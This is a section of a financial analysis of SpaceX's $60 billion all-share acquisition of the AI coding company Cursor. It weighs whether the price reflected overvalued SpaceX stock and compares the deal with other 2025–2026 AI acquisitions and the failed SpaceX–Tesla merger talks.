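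### Evidence that the price had come loose from value

IBTimes UK's *SpaceX's $60 Billion Cursor Deal Comes With a Twist* quotes Franco Granda, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who said the listing had given SpaceX "a premium currency" and that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels". It also quotes the investor Bill Ackman, who wrote that the purchase cost "materially less in dilution" because of SpaceX's high valuation.

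A high share price lets the buyer pay with fewer shares, but it lowers the real cost only if the shares are overpriced. Paying with 300 million shares worth $200 each costs the same as paying with 600 million shares worth $100 each. Ackman's argument therefore holds only if SpaceX's shares were trading above their value, or if the high price brought some other benefit, such as making it easier to attract staff.

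Morningstar's *SpaceX* described the shares as "significantly overvalued" when SpaceX announced the purchase. It estimated their fair value at $62 each and rated the uncertainty as very high. The next table shows what that estimate would mean for the deal. The last column accounts for the $10 billion that SpaceX would have owed if it had abandoned the purchase.

| True value of a SpaceX share | True cost of 465 million shares | Cursor's value at which buying and walking away cost the same |
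|---|---|---|
| $129, the market price | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 | $46 billion | $36 billion |
| $62, Morningstar's estimate | $29 billion | $19 billion |

If Morningstar was right, SpaceX's shareholders gained from the purchase as long as Cursor was worth more than about $19 billion to them. Cursor's owners would have received shares worth about $29 billion, almost exactly what investors valued the company at in November. The headline price would then have been double that valuation only because SpaceX paid in overpriced shares.

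SpaceX's own valuation makes this possible. At $129 a share, SpaceX traded at nearly 55 times its annualized second-quarter revenue of about $31 billion, and it paid 23 times Cursor's revenue to buy the company. By this rough measure, the purchase raised SpaceX's revenue per share by about 5%, even though it issued hundreds of millions of new shares. If Cursor's customers are more likely to leave than those of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, a dollar of Cursor's revenue may be worth less than a dollar of Starlink's, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of the deal.

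SpaceX could in principle also have paid in cash, since it had just raised about $74 billion after fees, so its choice of shares could point to overpricing. But it needed the cash for data centers, whatever its managers thought of the share price. The purchase would have used four-fifths of the money raised. The AI business alone had capital expenditure of $15.8 billion in the second quarter, and at that rate it would use up the full proceeds in less than five quarters.

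Some of SpaceX's plans suggested that it wanted to use shares for acquisitions. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had added a warning to its June prospectus that it might "issue a significant amount of equity" in future deals. Observers took this as a hint about a merger with the carmaker Tesla, Musk's other large company.

Goodwill is weaker evidence of overpricing. At the end of January, Cursor had $3.1 billion of assets, including $2.7 billion in cash, and about $550 million of liabilities. The price was more than $57 billion above its recorded net assets. Accountants will assign part of the difference to software and customer relationships, but SpaceX expected most of it to become goodwill. Buyers record a lot of goodwill whenever they pay a high price for a young software company, because the company's accounts leave out most of the value of its products and team. The goodwill shows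 that SpaceX paid for future growth, but not whether Cursor will achieve it.

### Evidence that the price was reasonable

Cursor's value had risen along with its sales. In November 2025, investors valued it at $29.3 billion, or 29 times its annualized revenue of about $1 billion. In April, PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) put annualized revenue at $2 billion, so the $60 billion price was 30 times sales. PitchBook called this "rich but not irrational". By June, annualized revenue had reached about $2.6 billion, making the $60 billion price 23 times sales.

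The figures are not perfectly comparable because the $2.6 billion counts only sales to businesses. Fortune gives $4 billion for 2026, which would reduce the ratio to 15. None of these figures is audited revenue for a full year. Even so, they show that the price could double between November and April without any change in what investors paid for each dollar of sales.

Before the SpaceX deal, Cursor was raising money from other investors at a valuation of $50 billion, according to PitchBook. SpaceX's price of $60 billion was 20% higher, an ordinary premium for full control of a company. The other investors were paying with cash, not overpriced shares, so SpaceX's share price cannot explain most of the $60 billion. However, investors who buy small stakes often get special protection against losses, so the price they pay overstates the value of the whole company. Investors in private AI companies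 may also have been caught up in the same boom as everyone else.

The earlier calculation for Anthropic assumed that an investor wants a return of 10% a year for ten years and that the business is worth 25 times its profit at the end. On the same assumptions, Cursor would have to be worth about $156 billion in 2036. If it kept 30% of its revenue as profit, it would need almost $21 billion of revenue, eight times the June figure. Its revenue would have to grow about 23% a year, slightly less than the 27% that buyers of Anthropic's shares needed at their December 3 price.

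A 30% profit margin may be too high for Cursor, because it has paid other AI developers for many of the models its customers use. At 15%, the required growth rises to 32% a year. Whether the price was reasonable therefore depends partly on how cheaply Cursor can run its own models instead, which is one of the main reasons the two companies gave for combining.

### What SpaceX wanted from Cursor

SpaceX gave three main reasons for its interest in Cursor: data, customers and a use for its computing capacity.

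Cursor's records of developers at work can include what a developer asked for, how the AI's code changed over several attempts and which design the developer chose. Coding is especially useful for training because a computer can run the code and check whether it works. SpaceX says in its prospectus that Cursor's data could improve Grok.

But SpaceX did not need to own Cursor to get some of these benefits. Nordqvist reports that Cursor was already contributing data, staff and software to the joint work under the April agreement. Ownership gave SpaceX lasting control and kept a rival from buying Cursor. Those advantages may be worth a lot, but nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate how much.

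Cursor's customers are a clearer benefit, because SpaceX could offer Grok inside a program that developers at large companies already used instead of taking the time to sell it to each company separately. Customers who chose Cursor because it let them switch between models from different AI companies might not welcome this. When the deal closed, neither company had said whether Cursor would keep the same access to competing models.

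Cursor wanted SpaceX's computing capacity because a shortage of chips had limited the models it could train. After the deal closed, Cursor said that access to SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were "also more economical to run", according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor pointed to Grok 4.6, released on August 12, as an early result of the joint work. SpaceX had committed to the purchase two months before that release, so it cannot have based its decision on the finished model.

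For SpaceX, the capacity was valuable with or without Cursor. In May, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $5 per chip per hour, including the surrounding equipment. If Cursor used 50,000 of the same chips, SpaceX would give up about $2.3 billion a year in revenue from an outside customer. Computing power was scarce in 2026, so a need to fill idle data centers was not a good reason for the purchase, as it would have been in a glut.

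### SpaceX's results after the purchase

SpaceX's AI business grew quickly in the company's first months on the stock market, but most of that growth had little to do with Cursor. The table combines figures from the prospectus, Nordqvist, SiliconANGLE (2026) and Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026).

| SpaceX's AI business in 2026 | Revenue | Operating loss | Capital expenditure |
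|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $0.8 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $2.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter | $7.6 billion | no separate figure | no separate figure |

In the second quarter, which ended before SpaceX owned Cursor, cloud contracts brought in $1.6 billion of SpaceX's AI revenue. One customer, probably Anthropic, supplied 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. SpaceX's shares fell 11% after these results, which suggests investors had expected even more. The closing figures for Cursor imply that the shares recovered at least part of that loss within days.

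In the third quarter, AI revenue passed Starlink's for the first time since the listing, and SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a public company. Gerut attributes these results partly to the Cursor acquisition, along with computing leases and Grok. But SpaceX owned Cursor for only 48 days of the quarter. At an annual rate of $2.6 billion to $4 billion, Cursor would have added $340 million to $530 million in those 48 days, or 7% to 10% of the $5 billion increase from the second quarter. Its contribution could have been somewhat larger if sales kept rising after June.

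Anthropic's contract matters much more, bringing in $3.75 billion a quarter at the full monthly fee, almost half of SpaceX's AI revenue. Either side can end it with 90 days' notice. The third-quarter results are therefore good evidence that SpaceX could rent out its data centers during a shortage, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Cursor was worth $60 billion.

They also put SpaceX in an awkward position. Anthropic, its largest AI customer, competes with Cursor in coding tools and has supplied Cursor with models. SpaceX's shareholders therefore have a financial interest in both sides of the competition. If Cursor and Grok take business from Anthropic, SpaceX may lose some of the rent Anthropic pays. If they fail, the $60 billion purchase will look worse, but the data centers may stay full.

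### Other AI acquisitions of 2025 and 2026

Large AI deals have taken very different forms, as the next table shows. The ratios use annual or annualized revenue from around the time of each deal, and several of the revenue figures come from press reports rather than audited accounts.

| Deal | Price | Payment | Price relative to yearly sales | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Wiz | $32 billion | Cash | About 46 times | Completed in March 2026 |
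| CoreWeave and Core Scientific | $9 billion | Shares, fixed ratio | About 18 times | Core Scientific's shareholders rejected it in October 2025 |
| OpenAI and Windsurf | About $3 billion | Not announced | About 37 times | Collapsed in July 2025 |
| SpaceX and xAI | $250 billion | Shares | About 78 times | Completed in February 2026 |
| SpaceX and Cursor | $60 billion | Shares, fixed value | About 30 times in April, 23 times in June | Completed in August 2026 |
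| SpaceX and Tesla | None agreed | Shares | None | Talks ended in December 2026 |

Google's purchase of Wiz, which makes security software for cloud computing, shows that a buyer can pay a very high price without using its own shares. In March 2025, Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, which had reported annualized revenue of about $700 million. Relative to sales, that was about one and a half times the price SpaceX agreed to pay for Cursor in April 2026. Wiz had turned down an offer of about $23 billion from Google in 2024.

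Because Google paid cash, it gained nothing from any overpricing of its own shares. If it paid too much, its shareholders bore the whole loss. Its willingness to pay cash suggests that high prices for fast-growing software companies had causes other than acquirers' expensive shares. Those causes could include competition among buyers, real hopes for growth or general overoptimism, but the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

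In July 2025 CoreWeave offered 0.1235 of its own shares for each share in the data center company Core Scientific. The offer was worth $20.40 a share at the time. Because the ratio was fixed, the offer's value fell with CoreWeave's share price, and by late October it was roughly $17, less than Core Scientific's share price. Two Seas Capital, a large Core Scientific shareholder, campaigned against the deal, and shareholders voted it down on October 30.

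With a fixed-value deal like Cursor's, Core Scientific's owners would still have been due $20.40 a share, and CoreWeave's shareholders would have borne the fall in their company's share price. The vote is also evidence that sellers examine the shares they are offered. The theory that companies pay for mergers with overpriced shares depends on sellers being in a hurry, poorly informed or rewarded for agreeing. Core Scientific's shareholders could compare the two companies' share prices every day, and they rejected the deal. CoreWeave, the company they declined to join, lost at least half of its market value in the autumn of 2026.

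Windsurf is the closest comparison for Cursor's business because it made the same kind of coding tool. OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion in 2025, but the deal fell through in July. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers. Within days Cognition, another developer of coding agents, agreed to buy the rest of the company, including its product, brand and customers, who were paying about $82 million a year.

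Google therefore spent most of the money on people and the right to use technology, and did not acquire the customers. Valuing a coding tool by its sales alone can be misleading because it assumes the buyer wants the revenue, and Google was willing to pay almost the full price without getting any.

Windsurf also showed how much such companies depend on their suppliers. In June 2025, when OpenAI was expected to buy it, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude models. A supplier has little reason to help a product owned by a rival. Cursor faces the same risk under SpaceX. However, Cursor is much larger and has begun to train its own models, and Anthropic would lose sales by cutting it off.

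### The earlier merger with xAI

SpaceX's merger with xAI is harder to defend on price than its purchase of Cursor. The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, about 78 times its 2025 revenue, and xAI lost about two dollars for each dollar of sales. Musk controlled both companies, and neither had a public share price. PitchBook's estimates suggest that almost all of SpaceX's own profit before interest, tax and depreciation came from Starlink.

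If the companies overvalued xAI relative to SpaceX, the deal transferred value from people who had owned only SpaceX shares to people who had owned only xAI shares. If they overvalued both by the same percentage, neither group gained at the other's expense, because the shares exchanged were equally overpriced. Musk owned large stakes in both, so an error in the exchange ratio would have mattered less to him than to most other shareholders.

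Later results make the $250 billion price look better. AI revenue was $7.6 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $30 billion a year, so the price is only about eight times annualized revenue. But SpaceX also put more than $23 billion into the AI business in the first half of 2026, and much of the new revenue comes from renting out data center equipment bought with that money. A fair judgment of the merger would subtract the cost of the data centers before crediting their income to the company SpaceX bought in February.

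The listing price is another reason for caution about the February valuation. At $135 a share, buyers valued SpaceX and xAI at about $1.69 trillion, excluding the $75 billion of new money. That was 35% more than their valuation in the merger four months earlier. Either the companies had become much more valuable, helped by contracts such as Anthropic's, or at least one of the valuations was wrong.

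### Why the merger with Tesla failed

SpaceX's shares were less useful for buying Tesla. In October, Musk argued that combining the companies would help them work together on chip design, robotics and software, according to *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026). *SpaceX and Tesla Advance All-Stock Merger Talks Amid AI and Chip Push* (SatNews, 2026) reported that on December 1 the companies were still discussing an all-stock merger.

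Merger talks between SpaceX and Tesla ended on December 7. Each had appointed a special committee to negotiate, and Musk took no part because of his conflict of interest. Tesla told investors that the committees could not agree on terms, including valuation, and SpaceX cited "price and other terms", according to Inquisitr's *Tesla shares fall 8.7% as Elon Musk's SpaceX merger talks end* (2026). Both companies dissolved their committees, and SpaceX said it would continue on its own. The merger would have created a company worth an estimated $3.4 trillion.

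Landymore (2026), in *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX*, cites a report that investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to demand a premium of about 20%. The analyst Dan Ives thought they needed at least $475 a share. Because SpaceX would have paid in its own shares, the argument was about an exchange ratio:

SpaceX shares per Tesla share = Tesla's share price × (1 + premium) / SpaceX's share price

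If SpaceX's committee had thought its shares were far more overpriced than Tesla's, it should have been glad to pay a 20% premium. Its refusal suggests that it did not see such a large difference. That view would not be surprising even if SpaceX's shares were expensive, because Tesla's price also depended heavily on hopes for robots and self-driving cars.

Tesla's shares fell 8.7% on the news. If the fall reflected only the lost chance of a 20% premium, investors had thought a deal about as likely as not. Suppose Tesla is worth $100 a share without a merger. With a 48% chance of receiving $120, it should trade at $109.60, and losing that chance would lower the price by about 8.8%. Some of the fall may instead reflect disappointment about the companies' joint projects, in which case investors had thought a deal less likely.

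Different voting rules help explain why the Cursor purchase went through and the Tesla merger did not. Musk held about 82% of the votes at SpaceX after the listing but only around 20% at Tesla. Granda said that his control of SpaceX "removes the last bit of friction" from its acquisitions. Outside shareholders in SpaceX had little power to object to the price of Cursor, whereas Tesla's committee had to consider that investors could vote against a bad offer.

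### What one deal can show about the whole market

The price of Cursor depended on at least three things that outsiders cannot observe: what Cursor was worth by itself, how much more it was worth to SpaceX, and what SpaceX's shares were really worth. Very different combinations of these three values can lead to the same deal.

| | Cursor alone | Extra value to SpaceX | True value of the shares SpaceX paid |
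|---|---|---|---|
| Fair price without any help | $60 billion | none | $60 billion |
| Fair price because of the benefits | $40 billion | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Fair exchange of overpriced shares | $29 billion | none | $29 billion |
| SpaceX paid too much | $29 billion | none | $60 billion |

The terms of the deal alone are not enough to tell which row is right, but other information can narrow the choice. The planned fundraising at $50 billion favors the first two rows, and Morningstar's estimate favors the third. The last two rows will look unlikely if Cursor's revenue multiplies over the next few years while it switches to cheaper models of its own. If SpaceX instead writes off most of the goodwill, the first two rows will look unlikely.

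Knowing whether SpaceX paid a fair price for Cursor would help little in judging the share prices of Nvidia or Microsoft. The $60 billion deal equaled less than 0.1% of the US stock market's value in November. One man controlled SpaceX, and a small group of founders and investors owned Cursor. Trading by millions of people, many of whom could sell if they thought a price too high, sets the share prices of the largest listed companies.

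Cursor, Wiz, Windsurf and the proposed Tesla merger are also not a fair sample of AI acquisitions, because they attract attention for being large or strange. The studies that linked mergers to overpriced shares needed thousands of deals, and economists still disagree about how to interpret the evidence. A comparable test for the AI boom would include small, ordinary purchases and measure whether the most highly priced buyers paid in shares more often than similar companies did.

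The Cursor deal still provides some evidence that the market is overpriced. SpaceX, despite large AI losses, raised $75 billion and then used new shares to buy a three-year-old product for $60 billion, and investors continued to hold its stock. That seems somewhat more likely in an overpriced market than in a cautious one. If a deal like this is one and a half times as likely during a bubble as at other times, someone who thought the chance of a bubble was 50% should raise it to 60%. That factor is a guess, but a much larger one would be hard to defend, because Google paid even more relative to sales for Wiz, and paid in cash.
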